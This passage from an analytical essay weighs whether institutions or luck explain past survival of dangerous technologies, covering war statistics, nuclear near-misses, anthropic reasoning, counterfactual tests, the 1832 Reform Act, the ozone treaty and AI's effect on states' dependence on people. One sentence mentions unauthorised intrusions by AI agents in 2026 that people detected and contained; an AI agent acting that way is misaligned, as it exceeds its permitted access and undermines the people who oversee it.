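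These numbers show that the very low levels of violence in the early 2000s did not last, but they are weaker evidence against the longer-term claim. Uppsala counts a conflict once it has caused 25 battle deaths in a year, so several of the eight conflicts between states were far smaller than the wars in Clauset's list. There are also many more states now than in 1946. Battle deaths in 2025 came to about 2 per 100,000 people worldwide, compared with about 120 in an average year of the Second World War.

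The war in Ukraine easily qualifies as large by Clauset's definition. But it appears to be the only interstate war that large to begin between 2004 and 2025, so large wars have not returned to their pre-1940 rate of one every six years. No two great powers have fought each other directly on the scale of the world wars either. The war in Ukraine also caused most of the battle deaths in 2025, as expected with a heavy-tailed distribution, so a ceasefire or an escalation there could change the apparent trend within a year.

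### Whether institutions caused the decline

Even if wars did become rarer, institutions built to control nuclear weapons may not be the reason. In the Project Mars data, about 1.5 conventional wars began each year in the nineteenth century, 1.04 between 1900 and 1950, and 0.8 after 1950, so about two thirds of the fall came before the nuclear age had properly begun. Some of the early wars were colonial conquests, which became rarer partly because few independent peoples were left to conquer.

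Relations between the great powers also became more peaceful well before 1945. Gat (2019), in *Is War Declining*, notes that the three longest periods of peace between them all came after 1815, and that two of these, lasting 39 and 43 years, came before nuclear weapons. He therefore looks for causes that began in the nineteenth century. The 43-year peace began in 1871 and ended with the First World War. Early in 1914, someone could reasonably have argued from this evidence that the great powers had learned to live with industrial weapons.

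Spagat and his colleagues offer a historical explanation for a break in 1950. In Korea, each side tried to conquer the other's half of the country and failed, with enormous losses. They argue that American, Soviet and Chinese leaders learned from this to keep their wars limited and to manage their rivalry. To explain later decades, they add United Nations peacekeeping, the completion of decolonisation, a shift towards more humane ways of fighting and the end of the Cold War.

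This account is plausible, and some of the historians they cite had identified Korea as a turning point long before the statistical work. But if the statistical break had come in 1945 or 1965, historians could have explained that well too. Only some of the causes are institutions. Fear of nuclear weapons might have restrained leaders without any treaty or international body, and decolonisation reduced one kind of war by removing the empires people were fighting to leave.

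The evidence that particular institutions reduce war is mixed. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* re-examines an earlier study that linked trade and alliances to fewer military disputes between states. The effect was no longer significant when the re-examination tested full-scale wars instead of disputes. Wars are much rarer than disputes, so the test may have missed a real effect, but having fewer disputes does not necessarily make a country safer from a major war.

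Clauset suggests that peace in one region may have coincided with more war in others. Europe became calmer after 1945, while conflicts became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. If the great powers moved some of their fighting to other people's countries, someone who studied only Europe would credit institutions with preventing wars that had partly moved elsewhere. In a statement from the University of Colorado Boulder (2018), he adds that leaders strongly influence particular wars but seem to have less effect on the pattern over centuries.

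None of this shows that the institutions failed. Even if they had cut the risk of a very large war to a quarter of its former level, as in the invented example, 80 years of data could not have proved it. Battle deaths also cannot show how much of the peace was luck, because a nuclear crisis that ends without fighting adds nothing to the count, however close it came to war.

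## Nuclear near-misses, luck and the survival of observers

Historians study near-misses, events that could have ended in disaster but did not, to find out whether good institutions or luck prevented the use of nuclear weapons after 1945. Three of the best documented involved a Soviet submarine, an American computer and a Soviet satellite.

### The submarine B-59, 1962

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left the Arctic for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo that the US Navy knew nothing about. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack pierced the hull. When the Cuban missile crisis began, the US Navy planned to drop small explosive charges to signal submarines to surface. American diplomats sent Moscow a notice of this procedure, but the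 Soviet commanders later said they never received it.

On the night of 27 October, with its batteries exhausted and American ships hunting it, B-59 came to the surface. The National Security Archive (2022) has pieced together what followed, mostly from the recollections of Soviet submariners:

1. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, who was travelling on B-59.
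2. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres overhead, shone searchlights at the tower and fired their cannon past the boat.
3. Savitsky thought that war had started. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo.
4. He couldn't get below quickly, because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway.
5. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

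The evidence for this is thin. Savitsky died before the story came out. Arkhipov gave one public talk about that night, in 1997, and did not mention the nuclear torpedo or his own role. He said that the captain "physically could not give any orders" because of the shock, in a passage that the National Security Archive reproduces. None of the men who described the order had been on the tower, and one of them, Ryurik Ketov, was commanding a different submarine. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) records one version in which Arkhipov refused to permit a launch that Savitsky wanted, and another in which he calmed a captain who was never close to firing.

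If the fullest account is right, a blocked stairway and one calm officer kept the order from reaching the torpedo crew. Even if the order had reached them, the crew would still have had to prepare and fire the weapon, and Kennedy and Khrushchev would then have had to decide whether one nuclear explosion at sea would lead to a wider war.

### The NORAD false alarm, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Software that NORAD used to simulate such an attack when testing its computers had got into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, and most accounts still blame the tape. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) calls this a distortion and adds that NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the precise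 failure.

The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without the president aboard. Duty officers called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that would have included him. Meanwhile, they compared the display with data from the sensors that were supposed to be feeding it. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars had detected none, and the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches.

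Defence Secretary Harold Brown gave the official account in a report sent to President Carter with the memo *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). He wrote that officers noticed discrepancies within 60 seconds and rejected the warning in under six minutes, and that no nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert. But Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists adds that bomber crews boarded their planes. In its headline for a later set of documents, the National Security Archive reports that, eight minutes after the warning, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Brown had the best access to the records but also the strongest reason to reassure the president.

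In the usual telling, an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report that 2,200 missiles were coming, and Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned that the alarm was false. This call, the best-known detail of the story, probably took place on a different night. After new documents appeared in 2020, Kimball redated it to 3 June 1980, when a NORAD computer sent out false missile counts. The Pentagon blamed the error on a failed 46-cent chip.

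### Petrov's alarm, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Tensions were already high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, according to the US government-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

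Petrov reported that the alarm was false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons: he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for the flames of missile engines.

The computer that alerted Petrov sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and he added his judgement that this one was wrong. At least three more command centres would have assessed it, the last of them at the General Staff. This contradicts the popular version, in which Petrov saved the world by keeping the warning to himself, and Kimball's claim that he refused to pass it to Moscow.

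Soviet forces were also organised to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate with whatever survived. If the General Staff had believed the alarm, it would probably have issued only a preliminary command readying the missile forces to retaliate, then waited for explosions on Soviet soil. Several barriers to a launch therefore remained, but nobody knows how frightened commanders would have behaved if Petrov had confirmed the attack, and he couldn't have known either.

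### How researchers compiled the lists

These three incidents are famous because they make good stories, so researchers have tried to assemble longer lists. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the London institute Chatham House that draws on declassified documents, testimony and interviews. They looked for cases in which misjudgement or misperception nearly led to nuclear use, so they excluded accidents with the weapons themselves and the Berlin crisis of 1961, which they thought escalated through deliberate hedging by both sides.

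Lewis and colleagues warn that their cases may be "only the visible part of a much larger iceberg". The United States and Britain also look worse than they should, because they release more documents than other nuclear powers. Almost nothing is public about incidents in China or North Korea.

Suppose each of the 13 cases independently had the same chance of ending in nuclear war. If that chance was one in two, the chance of surviving them all was 1 in 8,192. At one in ten it was about 25%, and at one in a hundred about 88%. Survival is therefore strong evidence against a one-in-two chance, but it is only about 3.5 times as likely at one in a hundred as at one in ten. Even that ratio overstates the evidence, because four of the cases fell within about eight weeks in the autumn of 1962 and were hardly independent.

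Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents, including the Second World War, the only nuclear war so far. They drew on ten earlier surveys, including the Chatham House report, so the two lists are not independent. Their search was more thorough for some kinds of incident than for others, and they expect that they found a larger share of the American cases than of others. They did not score how close each incident came to war, because experts disagree too much about that. Some entries, such as attempts by terrorist groups to obtain a weapon, are very loosely connected with nuclear war. In a chapter on using case studies to assess nuclear risk, Bennett counts twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or may have considered using them, and thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation.

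Two kinds of event are missing from all these lists. The first is false alarms that staff dismissed so quickly that nobody wrote about them. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, noted in 1979 that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence". Counting them all would make each alarm look safer. The second is near-misses that governments have kept secret, as the Soviet submariners tried to do with B-59 for almost 40 years. Including these would make the whole period look more dangerous, and nobody knows which group matters more.

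### Luck or safeguards

In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), the French strategist Bruno Tertrais argued that no incident since 1945 had come close to nuclear war. He thinks careful leaders and working procedures explain the record well enough without luck. Brown had read the 1979 alarm the same way. He told Carter that the system had been designed to let human judgement override computer mistakes, and had done so. Brzezinski summarised Brown's conclusion for Carter as a vindication of the system.

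The political scientist Scott Sagan drew the opposite lesson in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He applied the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious failures will eventually happen in any system that has parts interacting in complicated ways and leaves little time to correct errors. Sagan argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 were signs of deeper faults in the command system, and that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless technician. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that night, or if relations had been much worse, American officers might have launched bombers.

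A hypothetical example shows why Sagan's readers worry more about false alarms than the average alarm would suggest. Suppose a false alarm leads to war only if three independent checks all fail. In calm times each check fails once in ten alarms, so all three fail once in a thousand. In a severe crisis each fails half the time, so all three fail once in eight. If 99 alarms come in calm times and one comes in a crisis, the crisis alarm carries more risk than the other 99 together. A long record of staff handling alarms well in calm times would be almost no evidence about the risk from an alarm in a crisis.

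Benoît Pelopidas, a co-author of the Chatham House report, has argued that scholars neglect luck because they assume that whatever turned out well was under control. He thinks some crises ended safely because of things nobody controlled, or because somebody broke the rules. Lewis and colleagues likewise find that individuals prevented disaster "often in disobedience of protocol", which makes it hard to credit the protocol for the outcome in those cases.

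Much of this dispute is about whether to count a sensible officer as part of the system. Tertrais could argue that armed forces put experienced people in such posts to use their judgement, while Pelopidas could ask whether the next officer on the rota would have done the same. Petrov doubted it, and later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers whom the army had taught to obey. His word alone can't settle what another officer would have done.

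The three incidents support different sides. The 1979 alarm best supports Tertrais, because separate sensors contradicted the display and officers in several places noticed. B-59 best supports Pelopidas, if the fullest account is true, because no procedure required the signalling officer to be in the stairway. Petrov's alarm falls between them. The unauthorised intrusions that AI agents carried out in 2026 can be read in the same two ways, because people detected and contained them but might not contain the next ones.

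The American alarms provide some evidence that people corrected faults after a near-miss. Before November 1979 NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get one for lack of funds. It got one after that month's alarm. When the false counts appeared the following June, NORAD launched no fighters, and the president's command post taxied into position but stayed on the ground. Even so, bomber crews started their engines, and the Pacific command's airborne post took off after officers had judged the warning false. The military had corrected the November fault and improved its response, but a different fault caused the June alarm, and Brown told Carter to expect another.

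### How people learn from a narrow escape

Shulman's larger worry in 1979 was "complacency" about false alerts. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making at Georgetown University, published experiments on this kind of complacency in 2008. In one, people assessed the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. They rated the lucky manager nearly as highly as the successful one and well above the one who had failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

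In another experiment, people decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Everyone was told the chance of damage, but some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. This group was more willing to drive, even though the earlier storms would have been a good reason for less fear only if the odds were unknown. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the rover's earlier survival had made the same odds feel less dangerous.

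Later experiments with Matthew Cronin qualified this. People became less willing to protect themselves after reading that a house had come through a hurricane undamaged, but more willing if the story emphasised how close it had come to disaster. Volunteers answering questions about imaginary storms may not react as generals would in a real crisis, but the nuclear record is consistent with this difference. The Cuban crisis badly frightened both governments, and the following year they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. Carter heard the 1979 alarm described as a vindication. The Americans could learn nothing from B-59 for decades because they didn't know how close it might have come to disaster.

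### The anthropic shadow

Survivors also face a more basic problem, an observer selection effect, which is a bias that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to record them. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, describes a form of this bias for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Scientists estimate how often these events occur from traces of past ones, but no human could find traces in our own past of an event that would have prevented humans from existing.

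Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the probability that observers would exist today if it had. Among all the possible histories that contain observers today, the share with a catastrophe in them is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Observers who trusted their own record would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. The formula is the same as the earlier one for missing failures, but here a failure is missing because no one survives to record it.

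Applied to nuclear weapons, the idea appears to remove most of the reassurance from a long peace. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of getting through 80 years is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. At 10% a year, it is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 0.02%. On ordinary updating, 80 years of survival therefore favours the lower risk by about 2,000 to 1. But if nuclear war would kill everyone and we treat our survival as a given, anyone able to ask the question would find that they had survived, whichever risk was true, so the 80 years would favour neither.

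Critics object to treating survival as a given. The philosopher John Leslie had already given the standard counterexample in *Universes* (1989). A prisoner faces a firing squad, and every shot misses. He couldn't have observed any other outcome, yet he has excellent reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Similarly, if 10,000 planets each face a 1% yearly risk of extinction and another 10,000 each face a 10% risk, after 80 years about 4,475 of the safer planets will still have people on them, compared with about two of the more dangerous ones. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet she is on should think it much more likely that she is on a safer one.

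One possible reply is that we are comparing two theories about a single world, not drawing a planet at random. Jessica Taylor argued in a 2023 post, *SSA Rejects Anthropic Shadow, Too*, that survival still counts as evidence even under the rule that seemed most favorable to the anthropic shadow. Under that rule, people reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who ever live. In a very dangerous world, most people of the nuclear age would live in its first few years, before the war. Finding oneself 80 years into the nuclear age therefore suggests a safer world.

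The critics seem to have the stronger argument, but the question matters less for nuclear war because such a war would probably leave observers. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, calls it a global catastrophe but not a threat to humanity's existence. He stresses that the effects are uncertain, especially those of a nuclear winter. Suppose a war would leave a tenth as many observers as peace would. Even someone who takes the existence of observers as given should then expect most observers in a 10%-risk world to be survivors of a war. Seeing no war would still favour the 1% risk by about 400 to 1.

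Eighty years without nuclear war is good evidence that the risk was far below 10% a year. It is much weaker evidence that governments made the risk small. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through 80 years without nuclear war is about 92%, only about twice the chance at 1%. Yet over the next hundred years, a steady annual risk of 0.1% would give about a 10% chance of nuclear war, while 1% would give about 63%.

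## Judging how close a transition came to failing

Calling an event a near-miss makes a counterfactual claim about what would have happened if the past had gone differently. Optimists also make counterfactual claims when they credit treaties or careful officers with keeping the peace, since this implies that war would have been more likely without them. Nobody can observe the alternative in either case, so political scientists have proposed tests for separating careful counterfactuals from careless ones.

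### Small changes and stated links

*Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon 1991) describes two ways to test whether one thing caused another, which are comparing real cases with and without the supposed cause and imagining how a real case would have gone without it. The first method doesn't help much with the Long Peace, because great powers have had nuclear weapons for almost the whole period. John Mueller, who thinks those weapons made little difference, therefore had to describe a post-war world without them. He argued that the memory of the Second World War, the superpowers' satisfaction with what they had and the fear of another huge conventional war would have kept the peace anyway.

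Fearon's main test is "cotenability", a term he takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. If we change one fact about the past, the other facts our argument relies on must still be able to hold. For example, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued that European leaders' faith in attacking first was a major cause of the First World War. Without it, he reasoned, they would have mobilised more slowly and had time to correct their mistakes. Scott Sagan replied that purely defensive armies could not have protected their countries' allies, which might have led to other wars. If Sagan is right, we can't remove the faith in attacking first and leave the rest of 1914 as it was.

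Small changes pass this test more easily. A minister who hesitated between two choices could have made the other one in an otherwise identical world, but a Europe without nationalism would have differed in many other ways. The imagined change need not have been possible. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that any theory good enough to describe nineteenth-century America without railways would also show that railways were bound to appear. Fearon answers that even an inevitable event can be a cause, and that the test depends on what else would have changed with it.

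Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, propose six criteria:

1. State exactly what changes and what follows from it.
2. Make sure the assumptions are compatible with one another.
3. Rewrite as little known history as possible.
4. Use causal links that fit well-established theories.
5. Use causal links that fit well-established statistics.
6. Look for other consequences of the same causal links, and check them against real events.

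The claim that a clear stairway on B-59 would have let the captain's order through is fairly strong by these criteria. The further claim that it would have led to nuclear war is much weaker, because it depends on several more steps that nobody can check.

### Are counterfactuals only preferences?

The historian Richard Evans argues in *Altered Pasts* (2014) that many counterfactuals mainly express their writers' wishes. Some conservative British historians have imagined Britain staying out of the First World War and keeping its empire. Evans also objects that such writers change one event and then assume that decades of history would follow the course they want, with no further accidents. If a story has ten steps and each is 90% likely given the one before, the whole story has about a 35% chance of being right. The political scientist Jack Levy notes that politicians also use counterfactuals,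 defending a policy by describing the disasters they say any alternative would have brought.

The usual reply is that every causal claim implies a counterfactual. The claim that factory laws helped Britain adjust implies that Britain would have adjusted less well without them. Statistical studies need similar assumptions. Feigenbaum and Gross, who compared telephone operators in converted cities with operators elsewhere, had to assume that the two groups would have fared alike if AT&T had not converted any of the cities. In *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow concludes that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, since both depend on their assumptions, their logic and their fit with the evidence. He also finds many of the proposed criteria too restrictive.

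This reply shows that historians can't avoid counterfactuals, but it doesn't make any particular one reliable. Evans's criticism still applies to those that cover the longest periods, including some that optimists use. For example, someone who says that Britain would be poor today if Parliament had protected the weavers is predicting how two centuries of history would have gone differently.

### Hindsight and imagination

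In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects people's estimates of how likely it was. Israeli students read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Another group read that the Gurkhas had won and gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among students who didn't know the result. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, but they still rated it too likely.

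In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Philip Tetlock and Lebow reported an opposite error. They asked experts how likely peaceful and violent ends to the Cuban missile crisis had been at different points in it. Some of the experts also considered the violent endings in detail, divided by whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean, how many people died and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. These experts gave violence a higher total probability than the others did, and their probabilities for all the outcomes added up to more than one.

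Suppose an expert first puts peace at 80% and war at 20%. When asked about four kinds of war separately, she gives each 10%. War now totals 40%, but she still gives peace 80%, so her probabilities add up to 120%. Scaling them down to 100% would put peace at 67% and war at 33%. That makes her numbers consistent, but it doesn't show that 33% is closer to the truth than 20%. She may have overlooked some routes to war at first, or the details may have made unlikely routes seem likely.

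Hindsight probably makes complacent readers overrate the chance of the good outcome they know about. They can partly correct for this by looking at what people predicted beforehand, as with the foreign newspapers that expected China to beat Japan in 1894. Alarmed readers may instead overrate the chance of disaster, because a list of near-misses can lead them to imagine one disaster after another in detail. For each incident, they should also estimate the chance of a safe ending, and check that the chances of all the possible outcomes add up to 100%.

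Tetlock and Lebow also found some support for Evans's suspicion. Experts who believed strongly in a general theory, such as nuclear deterrence, tended to reject stories in which a small change would have led to an outcome their theory made unlikely. More open-minded experts resisted such stories less but were more prone to give probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

### The reform crisis of 1830 to 1832

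British parliamentary reform is a good test case because much of it depended on recorded votes. In 1830 Manchester, Birmingham and Leeds had no members of Parliament of their own, while Dunwich, a medieval port that had mostly fallen into the sea, had two members and about 33 voters. The Great Reform Act of 1832 moved seats from such places to the industrial cities and the counties, and raised the share of the English population who could vote from 2–3% to 4–6%. Factory and municipal reforms soon followed. Whig historians such as G. M. Trevelyan admired the Act as a timely concession that prevented a revolution.

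On 23 March 1831, the House of Commons approved the reform bill in principle by 302 votes to 301. If one supporter had voted the other way, the bill would have lost. This is as small a change as Fearon could ask for, but its consequences are less clear. Four weeks later the prime minister, Earl Grey, lost a vote on part of the bill. He then persuaded King William IV to call an election, which the reformers won easily. A defeat in March might therefore only have brought the election forward. But William had been reluctant to allow one, and if he had refused, Grey might have had to resign.

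In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck studied how 466 English members voted that night. They compared the votes with each member's party, the petitions from his constituency, the size of peaceful and violent protests in his county, and whether he stood to gain or lose from the new rules. Petitions and peaceful agitation influenced members more than urban violence did, and rural violence had no clear effect. By their estimates, the bill would not have won a majority without public pressure and members' self-interest.

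With a majority of one, however, almost any influence could have been decisive. Nine English Tories were absent, and two more votes against would have defeated the bill. Fearon discusses a similar puzzle, which goes back to Blaise Pascal. If a shorter nose on Cleopatra would have changed history, did her nose cause the First World War? One of Fearon's answers is that a cause must not only be necessary for an event but must also have made it more likely than the many others that could have followed. Petitions meet this standard better than chance absences do, because they moved votes in a consistent direction.

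The 1831 election provides stronger evidence about violence. Between August 1830 and the following spring, farm labourers in southern and eastern England burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines in the Swing riots. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby moved further towards the reformers, even after allowing for how they had voted in 1826. The riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which came before most of them.

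The reformers' average share of a constituency's seats rose from 43% in 1830 to 57% in 1831. By the simplest estimate, the riots explain about half of this rise. A second method uses travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent, which helps predict where riots happened because they began there and spread along the roads. This and a third method give effects two to five times as large. The largest would mean that the reformers would have lost ground without the riots, which is hard to believe.

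The riots either helped reform pass or were necessary for it, depending on which estimate of their effect is right. The reformers gained 69 seats in England and Wales, and in July 1831 the Commons approved a new reform bill by a majority of 136. Each seat that changed sides altered the majority by two, so by a rough calculation, half the gains would still have given a comfortable majority of about 66. Without any of the gains, the vote would have been almost tied again.

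Even with a precise estimate, we would not know what would have happened in an England without riots. Aidt and Franck compare places with many riots and places with few, so their method cannot detect the effect of any fear that spread across the whole country. There is also a problem of cotenability, because we may not be able to remove the riots and hold everything else fixed. They grew out of poor harvests, low wages and the new threshing machines, and if England had been calm enough to avoid them, there might have been less pressure for reform in other ways too. The rural violence seems to have swayed voters but not the members of Parliament who voted in March, perhaps because voters in market towns saw the fires while most members lived elsewhere.

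The House of Lords rejected the bill in October 1831, then approved a revised version by only nine votes in April 1832. Grey resigned in May when the king would not promise to create enough new lords to pass it. The Duke of Wellington tried and failed to form a Tory government amid widespread protests, and the king agreed to Grey's demand.

Listing obstacles like this can make success look less likely than it was. If a bill faces five obstacles, has a 70% chance of clearing each and fails for good if it falls at any of them, it has only a 17% chance of passing. If it gets a second try at each obstacle with the same chance, its chance of passing rises to 62%. Grey's bill was closer to the second case, since its supporters recovered from a lost vote in the Commons, a rejection by the Lords and their own government's resignation. This particular Act came close to failing, but some reform within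 a generation was probably much more likely.

It is harder to judge whether Britain came close to revolution. The historian E. P. Thompson thought it came very close in autumn 1831 and again in May 1832. Other historians doubt it, because many reform leaders wanted to use the threat of an uprising without having to carry it out. The labourers whose riots helped the reformers gained little from the riots or the reform. Courts hanged 19 of them and sent nearly 500 to Australia, and the Act gave farm labourers no vote.

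### The ozone layer without a treaty

Scientists have much better tools for judging the case of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to limit CFCs. The treaty is one of the best examples of institutions responding to a dangerous technology.

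In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), the NASA scientist Paul Newman and his colleagues used a computer model of the atmosphere's chemistry, winds and temperatures to simulate a world without such limits. They assumed that production of ozone-destroying gases grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stayed fairly steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

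The chemistry is solid enough to show that unlimited CFCs would have been disastrous. It is less clear that a world without the treaty would have kept producing them. The United States had already banned them from most spray cans in 1978, and people would hardly have ignored rising skin cancer and failing crops for decades. A steadily thinning ozone layer may not be compatible with unchanged behaviour. If diplomats had failed in 1987, a later treaty or national bans might have prevented the worst. The simulation is therefore a better guide to the danger that limits on CFCs removed than to what would have happened without the 1987 treaty.

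In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared the prize with Molina and Rowland, said that bromine is about a hundred times as dangerous to ozone as chlorine, atom for atom. If industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he said, a catastrophic ozone hole could have appeared everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to identify the cause. Nobody had considered what either element might do to the ozone layer before 1974, and he concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky.

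Crutzen's example seriously challenges the view that the outcome was due entirely to good institutions, because the treaty depended on having time to notice the damage. But the example requires more than a small change to history. Seawater contains nearly 300 times as much chlorine as bromine, so manufacturers had good economic reasons to prefer chlorine. Some did make bromine compounds, mainly for fire extinguishers. High prices would not have guaranteed safety, though, because far less bromine than chlorine would have done the same harm.

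Newman and his colleagues could change the amount of CFCs in their model and calculate the result because the same chemical laws apply whatever the amount, and they could check the model against measurements of the real atmosphere. Aidt and Franck could estimate how pressure affected votes because hundreds of members voted under different amounts of it. William IV's decision was a single case, so there are no data on how often a king in his position would have given way. Historians can only judge that from his letters, his advisers and the choices he made in other crises. The ozone simulation also needed a judgement of this kind, because Newman's team could not work out from chemistry how long people would have gone on making CFCs.

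## Why institutions adapted, and whether the cause holds with AI

Like the ozone simulation, a forecast based on past adaptation needs a cause that still works under new conditions. In three of the best-known explanations of why institutions adapted, rulers or owners gave way to people they feared or needed.

### Votes in exchange for peace

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century to prevent revolutions. A promise to keep paying the crowd instead would have been worth little, they argued, because the elite could stop once the crowd went home. The vote was harder to take back, and it let poorer people set taxes themselves in later years.

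Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a revolution would be worth 15 to workers over ten years, the elite can pay them at most 5 a year, and workers can organise a credible revolt in only one of the ten years. They expect to be paid only in that year, and so to get 5 at most, which makes revolt the better choice. If the vote would bring them 2 a year, or 20 in all, they accept it instead of revolting. But if they could threaten a revolt in five of the ten years, the elite could prevent one by paying a little over 3 in each of those years, without giving workers the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson used this reasoning to explain why the government of imperial Germany, which faced a lasting threat from the socialist movement, built a welfare state without giving up much power.

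The Swing riots before the 1832 Reform Act fit the theory. A 2014 study by Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, who found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to widen the vote after revolutions in other countries, also fits the theory. The theory explains votes for women less well. New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893 by petitioning, and few politicians can have feared that they would revolt.

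### Soldiers and skilled workers

In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argued that governments taxed the rich heavily mainly because of mass warfare, since leaders who had conscripted ordinary men found it hard to justify low taxes on the wealthy. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, and countries that mobilised for the First World War raised their top rates much more than countries that stayed out. Political rights sometimes followed too, as in 1918, when Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and many women over 30. But Black Americans fought in both world wars, and most of those in the South still could not vote until 1965.

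Scheve and Stasavage, with Massimiliano Onorato, also traced the mass army to technology. Railways let governments move and feed huge armies, and missiles and precision weapons later made such armies less useful. That provides a small test of whether concessions last when states need fewer soldiers. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and its top income tax rate fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. Former conscripts nevertheless kept the vote, and the largest welfare programmes survived, but the government still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers.

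The third mechanism is the demand for skills. The economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav argued that factory owners came to support public schools because industry needed educated workers. They found that members of Parliament from areas with more skill-intensive industry were more likely to vote for England's 1902 Education Act. Kulveit and colleagues add that the need for schooling and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after about two generations. But the Soviet Union trained millions of engineers without sharing power with them. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan has found that after civil wars, governments often expanded primary schooling to teach obedience.

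In a chapter on AI and democracy, the political scientist Boix writes that industrialisation helped democracy by changing where people lived and what work they did, and by raising living standards. A rich automated economy might sustain democracy if democracy rests mainly on high living standards, but might undermine it if democracy rests on employers' need for workers.

### The argument from human participation

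Kulveit and colleagues take the second view and describe three ways states depend on people. Governments live largely on taxes from their citizens' work, so they have a reason to keep citizens educated and productive. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that badly mistreats their families risks a coup. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law. AI could weaken all three if most revenue came from the profits of AI companies, machines did the policing, and software drafted and interpreted laws too complex for people to follow.

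Kulveit and colleagues think that having the state tax AI and pay everyone an income would only shift the problem from the economy to the state. About 60% of American national income now goes to labour, so most people get their economic influence from their own work. Under this policy, they would get it from a state that no longer depended on them.

If this is right, even a perfect historical record would not show whether societies will adjust to AI. Suppose historians removed every bias discussed so far and found that 70 of 100 societies had adjusted to past technologies. If rulers in all 100 needed their people's labour, 70% is a good estimate for societies of that kind. It gives no information about a society whose rulers don't have that need, and more cases like the first 100 wouldn't help.

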